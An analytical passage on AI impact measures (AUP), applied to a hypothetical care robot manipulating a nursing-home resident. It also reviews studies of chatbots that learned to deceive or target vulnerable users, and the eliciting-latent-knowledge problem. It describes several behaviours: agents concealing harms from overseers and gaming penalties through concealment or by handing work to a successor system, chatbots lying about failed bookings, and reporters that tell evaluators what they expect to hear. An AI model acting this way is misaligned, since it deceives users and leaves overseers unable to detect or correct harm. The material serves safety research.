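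The signal is also weaker if the resident can block only a few of the goals. With thirty auxiliary goals that each have an attainable utility of 0.6, the scaled penalty is 0.67 if contradicting her makes all thirty certain. If contradicting her makes only one certain, the scaled penalty is $0.4/18\approx0.022$. At the default $\lambda$, a task reward of 0.015 is enough to outweigh that.

Without the nurse, the robot could stay silent now and contradict the resident a minute later. Attainable utility after silence would include that plan, as it does in the case of the off-switch that an agent could disable one step later. It would therefore also be 1.0, and the penalty for contradicting the resident would be zero.

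Looking further ahead does not fix this. It worked for the off-switch in the gridworlds because the idle agent lost its chance to disable the switch. While the robot in the nursing home waits, the resident's judgement stays intact and the robot can still impair it later. AUP penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve goals, but a robot that can impair someone at any time already has that ability. Designers could calculate the auxiliary values under plans that exclude manipulation, but they would first have to define manipulation, which the indirect signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

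### Approval incentives

Other people can object on the resident's behalf and may be able to switch the robot off. Turner expected this to give an AUP agent *approval incentives*, meaning reasons to avoid actions that would change its chance of being shut down. Shutdown reduces attainable utility for almost every goal, so an action that changes the chance of shutdown affects almost every term in the penalty.

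Suppose the staff switch the robot off before noon with probability 0.02 if it stays silent and 0.12 if it contradicts the resident. The probability is higher in the second case because someone may overhear. If a goal is worth 1 when the robot is still running at noon and 0 otherwise, contradicting the resident lowers attainable utility from 0.98 to 0.88, and the penalty is 0.10. To calculate this penalty, the robot needs to predict only the staff's reaction. Turner recommended that designers commit in advance not to switch the agent off early unless it signals a fault or they observe bad behaviour. The chance of shutdown would then depend more closely on whether people approve of what the agent does. He speculated that this would give the agent "a limited degree of value awareness".

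The penalty compares each action with what the agent expects to happen if it does nothing. In one of Turner's worked examples, an agent expects to stay on, but then a human unexpectedly prepares to press the off-switch. From then on, the penalty compares each action with being shut down.

Turner also stated the main limit of this incentive, which is that an agent might still do small, bad things if it was practically sure that people would not find out. Harms to minds often meet that condition. Someone who has lost a memory may not know it, and a visitor may attribute her confusion to age. Turner listed concealment as a way to game his penalty, because an agent can reduce the impact of people's reactions by hiding what it did.

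In a discussion of Turner's criteria for impact measures, a commenter asked whether an agent might cause extreme suffering in order to extort something from people. Turner replied that extortion would be hard to keep secret, so the agent's chance of being shut down would change. The commenter suggested the agent could force its victims to keep quiet. Turner said the answer would depend on the purpose of the extortion, and that any gain in power would also add to the penalty.

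A lower chance that the victim complains can also offset a higher chance that someone else intervenes. Suppose contradicting the resident adds five percentage points to the chance that a nurse notices and switches the robot off, but takes five points off the chance that the resident complains and gets it switched off. The total chance of shutdown is unchanged, so the penalty is zero. An impact measure can also penalise good behaviour. If the robot's kindness reduced the chance of shutdown from 0.12 to 0.02, the penalty would be 0.10, the same as for the contradiction that someone might overhear.

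### When opposition does not track harm

Variations of the tray example can separate a change in opposition from a harm. In each row of this table, the robot correctly predicts the resident's behaviour and will not get another chance to act before noon.

| What the robot does | Chance of clearing the tray after silence | Chance after the action | Penalty | Harm to her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
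| Impairs her judgement | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | yes |
| Makes her forget a holiday | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | yes |
| Frightens a resident who never objects | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | yes |
| Impairs a resident it can overrule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | yes |
| Truthfully explains why the tray has to go | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | no |
| Reminds her that she may refuse | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |

Losing a holiday memory adds no penalty because the memory has nothing to do with trays. A harm can also change her behaviour without changing the average. If confusion makes her forget to object on some days and object out of suspicion on others, she may still keep the tray 40% of the time.

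AUP does not depend on the robot's motives, so if the robot's chatter weakens the resident's resistance only as a by-product of its work, the gain counts as much as if the robot had intended it. But by-products undermine the claim that harms without a gain in power are rare, since that claim was about what agents have a reason to do. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, doubted the conjecture partly for this reason. She noted that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. An AI that designs viruses in a laboratory could let one escape without gaining anything.

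Turner considered a psychological version of this in his post on the conjecture. He imagined a traumatic event that leaves people unable to get what they want but affects no one else, including AIs. He counted this as a loss of human power, since traumatised people would be worse at almost everything. But AUP measures the AI's attainable utility, which by assumption has not changed, so the penalty for causing the event would be zero. The conjecture offers some reassurance that an AI would not cause such a trauma deliberately, but none that it would not cause one by accident.

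Some people and animals can offer little or no opposition, so harming them barely reduces it. Infants and many people with advanced dementia cannot stop a robot from doing anything. A parent or nurse may object on their behalf, and harming the infant or patient might increase that opposition, which would add to the penalty. The size of the penalty would then depend on how closely someone was watching. Turner remarked that breaking a fish tank, even an empty one, destroys a fish's ability to live there. An auxiliary goal about living in the tank might register the breakage, but not the fear of a fish in an intact tank.

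Simulated minds are an even harder case. Turner conceded in the same discussion of criteria that AUP does nothing to prevent "mindcrime", in which an AI harms conscious beings that it simulates while reasoning. Formal models of agents usually do not count an agent's reasoning as an effect on the world, so the penalty does not account for those beings.

Greater capability can weaken the signal too. If the resident's objections would stop the robot only one time in a hundred, silencing them raises the robot's chance of success by only 0.004. Turner himself raised a version of this problem. Even confining a superintelligent AI to a box might barely reduce how well it could achieve its goals, so perhaps nothing short of shutdown would change its measured power very much. The penalty for silencing people would then be smallest for the most capable agents, which are the most dangerous ones to be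 silenced by.

The last two rows of the table are false alarms. An honest explanation and a lie can both make someone more willing to hand over a tray, and AUP counts only the change in what the robot can do. The penalty for the honest explanation is three-quarters of the penalty for impairing her judgement. A milder deception that lowered her objection rate to 0.2 would have a penalty of 0.2, which is less than the penalty for the honest explanation. A version of AUP that counted only gains in what the robot can do would no longer discourage it from reminding her of her right to refuse, but would still discourage it from giving the honest explanation.

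### Simulations of human and AI power

The idea that an agent gains when people lose has some formal support, at least for direct opponents. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, proved a result about games in which the players' rewards always add up to a constant $c$. He defined a player's power as the most reward the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, given how the others play. He showed that

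$$\sum_i \text{Power}_i\ge c,$$

with equality exactly when every player is already responding as well as possible to the others.

Chess between two beginners shows why the sum can be larger. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, then $c=1$. Each beginner could win by exploiting the other's mistakes with perfect play, so their powers add up to about 2. As they improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes.

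If the robot and the resident were direct opponents, her impaired judgement would increase the robot's power in this way. Her own power would not change, because the definition assumes that she could still choose the best response, so the harm would appear only as an increase in the robot's power. The result does not apply to agents with compatible goals. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards do not compete for power at all, and a care robot's goals are usually somewhere between opposing the resident's and matching them.

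In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested intermediate cases by simulation. They put a "human" agent and an "AI" agent in a gridworld and drew their rewards independently, so neither had a reason to help or hurt the other. They trained the human as if it were alone, froze its behaviour, and then trained the AI against it. For every combination of positions, they calculated each agent's power as its average expected reward over many goals. They measured how the two powers correlated across positions.

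On an empty three-by-three grid, the correlation was about −0.5. Positions that were good for the AI therefore tended to be bad for the human, even though their goals were unrelated. The agents' rewards had to correlate by about 0.2 before the correlation between their powers rose to zero, though that threshold depends on how the researchers mixed shared and independent goals. They also used a maze with 31 open cells:

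| Planning horizon in the maze | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking brought short-sighted agents' interests closer together, because both did better when they kept apart. It had the opposite effect on far-sighted agents. The AI had the most power when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they raised $\gamma$ above 0.9.

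These negative correlations support the indirect signal less than they first seem to. AUP needs the AI's power to change when something happens to the human, and a correlation can arise without that. When the agents could share a cell, the AI's power hardly depended on where the human was, and the correlation arose mostly because the AI's position affected the human. The clearest exception was the dead-end corridor, where the AI could physically trap the human. So in these simulations, weakening the human would often have changed the AI's attainable utility very little.

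The evidence is limited because the human simulated on the grid has no beliefs or memory and never learns to oppose the AI. A real resident who can switch off a robot has more influence over it than the simulated human has over the AI. Still, the results are a reason to expect a strong signal only where people can obstruct the agent.

### Turner's revised penalty

A capable agent might also gain power without any change in its auxiliary values. Each value measures how well the agent *would* do if it pursued a particular auxiliary goal. The agent can keep that value constant by arranging to be held back whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal, while it becomes much better at pursuing its real one. Similarly, someone who tells their bank to block any payment towards a house could become very rich without becoming more able to buy one, so a penalty based on that ability would not reflect their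 new wealth.

Turner's response in 2020 was to drop the auxiliary goals and use the agent's own task reward, $R$. An agent seeks power to get more of $R$, so becoming more able to get $R$ is what the penalty should discourage. Write $V_R(s)$ for the attainable utility of the task from state $s$, and $s'$ for the next state. The revised penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid s,\varnothing]\big\}}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

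The numerator counts only gains and excludes reward that the agent collects immediately, so doing the task does not itself add to the penalty. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Turner chose this denominator because small gains can matter a great deal when an agent is already close to its maximum. He thought that an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, but that getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people.

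Suppose clearing the tray is now the robot's actual task, with a reward of 1, and the nurse is about to arrive. Contradicting the resident raises the robot's chance of success by 0.4, and doing nothing would forgo the same 0.4, so the penalty is exactly $\lambda$. If the resident's objections were so weak that silencing her raised that chance by only 0.004, the penalty would still be $\lambda$, because the denominator would shrink too. So the revision restores the signal for an agent that is almost certain to prevail. If the robot could contradict her at any time before noon, doing nothing would be just as good for now. Under Turner's rule, the agent does nothing when the two are equally good, so the robot would wait until its last chance and face the full penalty.

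In the off-switch gridworld, the original version without a model disabled its switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. The revised version did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. That is an improvement, but Turner reported only this one small test.

For by-product harms, the revision is worse than the original. If the robot's task is to deliver tablets and the resident never interferes with that, the robot incurs no penalty for ruining her judgement, even if she used to object to many other things. Under the original, an auxiliary goal about trays might have detected the change. Krakovna objected that the revised penalty cannot avoid side effects even in principle. In her laboratory example, it would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at designing viruses, but not for causing a pandemic.

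It is also unclear what the revised penalty requires of an agent. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the manager could repair machines, make people work longer hours, or use propaganda to get people to hand over their paperclips. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still thought there was a workable idea behind the proposal.

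The revised penalty also had a loophole, which a critic named Ofer first pointed out and Armstrong explained in detail. An agent could build a second system to do its work and then choose the no-op forever, which has no penalty. Armstrong wrote that the underlying problem is that an agent can restrict its own future actions and so change its measured attainable utility. Turner largely agreed but did not think this showed that the whole approach would fail.

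### Turner's later view

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner distinguished an agent that people can physically switch off from an agent that does not manipulate them into leaving it on. He thought some versions of AUP would help a lot to keep people able to switch the agent off in some settings. He did not think AUP helped much with manipulation, except when the agent would manipulate people to gain power and AUP stopped it from gaining that power. He added that people should not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction.

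The nursing-home examples suggest something close to this. AUP might deter the robot from wearing the resident down so that she no longer objects to anything it does. It is much less likely to deter the robot from lying about a fall to keep her off a wet floor, since the robot's only aim is to keep her in her chair until the floor dries.

Turner also described an idea from 2018 that would rely on reviewers instead of the victim's resistance. By default, the agent would press a button asking its engineers to inspect its plan, then wait a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would switch the agent off. An agent that expected to be switched off would have very little attainable utility under the default, so going ahead with the plan would count as a large gain. In the nursing home, staff might reject a plan to tell the resident that she had fallen, even if she would have believed it.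 Review could catch harms the victim would never notice, but only if the plan made them clear to the reviewers.

He had not pursued the idea, mostly because he had become more pessimistic about using impact measures to control very powerful AI. Even if designers had a reliable "impact knob", he expected competition to push companies to turn it up a little further each time, until somebody turned it too far. He also worried that training might produce an agent with a different goal from the one its designers specified, which a better penalty would not prevent. He has since added a notice to his posts on AUP saying it is a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He now thinks reward shapes an AI's behaviour during training but does not necessarily become its goal.

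Turner's conjecture also considered a single agent, which left out the combined effects of many systems. If each system gained only a little power from its effect on each user, the penalty on its own power might stay small even if the total harm was large.

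## What experiments and deployed systems show about unscored changes to users

None of the AI systems in the main studies of effects on users had an impact measure or the kind of penalty on preference shifts that researchers have tried in simulated recommender systems, so the results cannot show how well AUP would have worked. They do provide evidence on whether AI systems change people's minds as a side effect, and whether ratings, benchmark scores and other ordinary metrics detect the change. Some also offer clues about whether the people affected became less ready to oppose the system, which matters because the indirect signal depends on that readiness.

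Randomised trials are especially useful because a control group, much like the no-op in AUP, shows what would have happened to people if the system had not acted on them. Records of real conversations lack this baseline, so they can show that someone left a conversation with a false belief, but rarely that the chatbot caused it.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win their users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. Harmful behaviour appeared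 within a few rounds in all four settings:

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as a wish to abuse drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first, such as smoking | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
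| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging violence or theft, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with mostly sensible users. Each user had a short written background. Gullible, dependent users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging such acts, and independent users rewarded it for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behavior while behaving properly with the rest. It did so even when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

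Targeting like this is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who read 30 of these therapy conversations at random would have a 55% chance of seeing no exploitable users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also often missed it, with the trained chatbots scoring the same as the original model even when every user in training had been exploitable. When only 2% were exploitable, the scores did not differ.

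The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started discouraging them, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

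The booking lie gives the user a false belief. The therapy replies might change a real person's preferences and could make her life much worse. But the simulated user has no life outside the conversation, which ends after one reply, so the experiment provides no evidence about how much real people would suffer. It is still good evidence about what this kind of training encourages. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings, which seems plausible. They also trained over longer horizons of up to ten steps and did not see significantly more harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

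The chatbot treated the two groups differently, so its model must have distinguished them in some way. The harm was therefore mostly unscored, meaning that the training objective did not include it. Anca Dragan, a co-author, described the general problem in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She used to worry that a robot would not know what people cared about. Now she expects a model to know that people would disapprove, "but that's not the optimization target we give it".

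These users can oppose the chatbot only by giving it a bad rating, so an auxiliary goal about ratings might produce an indirect signal. Suppose the chance of a thumbs up from a gullible user is 0.4 after a no-op and 0.9 after encouragement. The penalty for encouragement is 0.5, but sound advice that raised an independent user's chance by the same amount would have the same penalty. In the booking setting even that signal could disappear, because a chatbot that says nothing on the first turn can still lie on the second.

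### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations that real users had on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The first two criteria correspond roughly to changes in beliefs and preferences. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately or to live by their values.

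A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion, for example, has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. When they compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. This is a fairly lenient test, since a model could pass it while regularly confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

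| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Users' ratings when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | above average |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | none found | below average |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% | below average |

The last column comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, which is why it includes value judgements.

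These rates are low, but a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 a day with a risk of severe distortion of beliefs, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The chatbot more often agreed too emphatically with something the user already suspected, such as that her family was spying on her, and she then expanded on the suspicion. It rarely made things up.

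Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. People who had apparently taken on a false belief also gave above-average ratings, and most of them expressed continued belief instead of regret. People who had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, were more likely to notice the harm. Some wrote that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me", and their ratings were well below average.

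So the same metric moved in opposite directions for two kinds of harm. A developer who watched for complaints would learn about some of the regretted messages but would count many of the false beliefs as successes. The false beliefs are therefore misread harms if the penalty relies on ratings. Users who regretted a message became more willing to oppose the chatbot, and a penalty that tracked complaints might have registered this. It is unclear whether users with false beliefs became less willing to oppose it, since many of them may have trusted the chatbot just as much when they arrived.

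High ratings could become a problem in training, because developers use human feedback to train *preference models*, which predict the responses that people will like and help shape a chatbot's behaviour. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. The model chose disempowering replies about as often when it had more replies to choose from, so it did little to encourage or discourage them.

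Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

Controlled experiments give better evidence about trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People who talked to the promoting chatbot rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who talked to the debunking one. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them.

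A more trusting user is presumably less likely to object, so this looks like the change in opposition that an indirect signal depends on. But the comparison is between two chatbots that both argued, rather than between a chatbot and a no-op. If promoting the theory left trust unchanged and debunking lowered it, AUP would penalise the debunking.

### Covert and open persuasion

The strongest evidence that AI systems do not easily change minds unnoticed comes from a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

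Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which appeared a week before their paper, argued that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

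AI can persuade people who agree to a debate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. Their advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. That may partly explain the weak covert effect, because a chatbot that has to wait for economic policy to come up and then stay inconspicuous cannot deliver nearly as much information.

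The null result is reassuring about political views, but it is hard to extend to the conversations in the Anthropic study. The covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, on a subject they may seldom have raised. In the worst Claude conversations, users repeatedly brought up their own lives and the chatbot agreed with them. An average can also hide large changes in a few people. In a system with 100 million users, even a shift of 1 percentage point would be equivalent to a million people changing sides.

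Neither form of persuasion would have produced much indirect signal, because someone who changes her mind about an economic policy can still contradict the chatbot, complain about it or stop using it. Even a 21-point shift could go unscored unless one of the auxiliary goals concerned the policy.

In these experiments the researchers set out to persuade people, so the changes were not side effects in the ordinary sense. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes closer to showing a side effect. People talked aloud with a language model over several turns, and their opinions shifted relative to a control group even when the model had no instruction to persuade. A developer who wanted only a pleasant conversation could therefore change users' opinions without intending to.

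Everyday advice seems to change what people do more than what they think. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to talk with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and the advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and grasp of economic concepts stayed largely the same. An impact measure would have needed to track behaviour to detect much of an effect in this trial, and that effect may have benefited people.

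*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a chatbot that was told either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbot did weaken people's views, and they were still less confident in them up to 21 days later. There was no evidence that it strengthened any views. Losing confidence in a view on housing is a much milder change than the resident's loss of confidence in her own judgement, but the result suggests that a few conversations can make people less sure of themselves for weeks.

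People can resist influence more easily if they know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. Without such a warning, people may not realise that anything has influenced them. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of the participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged its part in their decision. Following advice can be sensible, but an impact measure that used a goal based on asking people whether the AI had influenced them would have missed most of the influence.

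### Skills after the help has gone

The most informative experiments on changes in users' capacities test people again after the AI is taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) places one such experiment, a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, in its strongest tier of evidence. Students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems. When they later took an exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

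Practice scores, the obvious metric for a tutor, went up while the students learned less. Many of them may still have improved from their own starting point, so the harm appears only in comparison with the students who had no AI. An agent with an inaction baseline would make the right comparison, but its model would also have to predict how students perform when the tutor is absent.

Other trials found no such harm, or the opposite:

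| What people used | Result |
|---|---|
| AI coach for empathic communication, 968 people | Improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures |
| AI tutor compared with an active-learning class | Learned more in less time |
| AI tutor that coached instead of giving answers, over two years | Small gains, no larger than with ordinary practice software |
| AI assistance in a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues | Better results with help, no detectable loss or gain afterwards |

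The coaching result also comes from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, and the two tutoring results come from *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) is the source of the last result and also describes less encouraging experiments. In one, people gave up sooner and did worse at mathematics and reading right after brief AI help. In another, programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. The paper cautions that these results do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and that reporting less effort in critical thinking does not show that someone has become worse at it.

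AI assistants probably harm learning when they do the thinking and help when they make the learner think, but the trials randomised which tool people had, not how they thought while using it. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, only one adequately large randomised trial, a secondary-school experiment, has compared the two kinds of assistant on what people can do later without help.

An indirect signal might have registered the mathematics students' loss. A student who learns less may need the tutor more, so an auxiliary goal that counted future requests for help might become easier to achieve. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, provides some support for this. People who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, but they had chosen whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked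 more often. People also asked more when each request cost them less, so the number of requests partly reflects the cost of asking.

A student who needs a tutor may also still be able to oppose it, since losing some algebra does not stop the student from complaining. Opposition depends most on noticing when the system is wrong, and some findings about that ability are worrying. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment in which imperfect fact-checking advice from a language model made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they had the advice. In another experiment, people did better with AI help, but their accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined over several weeks.

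Even then, the penalty could be very small. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and a user who once caught 40% of the errors now catches 25%. The chance that she accepts the next answer rises from 98% to 98.75%, so an auxiliary goal of having that answer accepted adds a penalty of only 0.0075.

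## Getting a model to report what it knows about people

If a user's weakened judgement barely changes what an agent can achieve, a penalty based on auxiliary goals about answers, trays and tablets will barely reflect it. Designers could instead try to find out what the agent's model contains about her judgement. A language model that accurately predicts a confused person's next message probably uses information about her confusion somewhere in its calculations. If designers could extract that information reliably, they could base an auxiliary goal on it, and the penalty would respond to the loss of judgement itself.

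Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the story of a diamond in a guarded vault.

### The vault and its two reporters

An AI system operates the vault's locks and defences. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but most of the system's plans are too complicated for her to follow. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they rate highest.

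Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor must have accounted for the tampering in some form to predict correctly what the camera would show.

The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer the hard ones honestly. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

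- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports that.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every training case, because people get those cases right, so training does not favour either one. They disagree when a thief fools the camera so well that no viewer would notice. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people make systematic mistakes in the training answers, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

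Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case, and they found a counterexample to every method they considered. One idea was to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate where the predictor keeps track of the diamond. But as the predictor's model grows, the translation can become longer, while the human simulator stays the same size. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

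Five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved part of this formally. They call an answer *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it matches what the agent considers most likely. In their model, an evaluator rewards the agent for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. They consider agents that respond optimally to any change in conditions, and they prove two results:

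- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, unless the method has some way of favouring honest agents over others that perform equally well.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that success cannot be guaranteed, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback during training.

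### When the person supplying the labels is impaired

In the vault example, the thief fools the camera, but the people watching can still think clearly. In the nursing home example, the hidden fact is that the care robot has impaired the resident's judgement. The resident is both what needs protecting, like the diamond, and the obvious person to ask about the harm, like the people watching the camera.

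Suppose the staff train a reporter on 1,000 answers from residents who were asked whether their judgement is as good as it was last month, and 50 of them wrongly say yes. With the answers used as labels, a direct translator with accurate knowledge would disagree with 50 of them, while a reporter that predicts what each resident would say could match all 1,000. If impaired residents overrate themselves predictably, this is the case in which Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable agent learns to simulate the evaluator. The reporter's output would then be wrong about the harm, just as the residents' own ratings are.

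Nurses could supply the labels instead, which would remove many of the errors, but they can judge only the impairments they notice. A recall test marked against the resident's old diary would be better, because the tester knows the right answers independently. The ELK report has a similar proposal, in which the person who plans the tampering also labels the video, since that person knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this too. A reporter could simulate a human who checks for every trick that people know about. It would match all the labels and still miss a trick that nobody has thought of.

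Another of their proposals, comparing answers across similar cases, suits the nursing home. Two predicted futures might differ only in whether a friend quizzes the resident at four o'clock. The quiz cannot affect whether her judgement was impaired at noon, but a human simulator that bases its answers on everything a viewer would see might report an impairment at noon only in the future that includes the quiz. The staff could look for such discrepancies without knowing the true answer. Christiano and colleagues warn that a bad reporter could also learn to look consistent, though they were unsure whether it could do so with little enough computation for training to favour it.

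They also suggested ways to cope with mistaken labels. Training could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and a second AI could point out ways the person might be mistaken. Neither works well here, because an impaired resident may be completely confident even when she is mistaken, and an AI that keeps telling her how her memory might be wrong would be doing much the same thing as the robot that harmed her.

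### What the ELK report leaves out

Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to *narrow* questions, which have a clear answer for anyone who understands what happened. They mainly wanted to know whether the ordinary explanation of what people see is the true one. In one of their examples, Bob correctly names the capital of France, and the ordinary explanation is that he remembers it from school. If someone has replaced the part of his brain that held this memory with a tiny machine that produces the answer, a reporter that gives the ordinary explanation is plainly wrong. But if tiny machines only influence which number Bob picks when someone asks for a random one, it is acceptable for the reporter to call the choice random.

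Some harms to the resident are narrow by this standard. Suppose she tells a nurse that she fell yesterday, but she believes it only because the robot told her so. A reporter that gives the ordinary explanation, that she remembers falling, is wrong about something quite definite. Whether she can still recall last week is also a fairly clear question. A slow change in whom she wants to see is not a narrow harm, because people's wishes change for many reasons and she may find nothing wrong with the result.

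The report explicitly leaves this kind of subtle manipulation outside narrow ELK. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote his time to making paperclips. He never notices anything wrong. They would compare many futures that looked equally good to him beforehand, in which he saw different advertisements, rather than ask the AI to detect the manipulation. In almost all of these futures he thinks a life of making paperclips would be bad, so the one future in which he approves of it should count for little.

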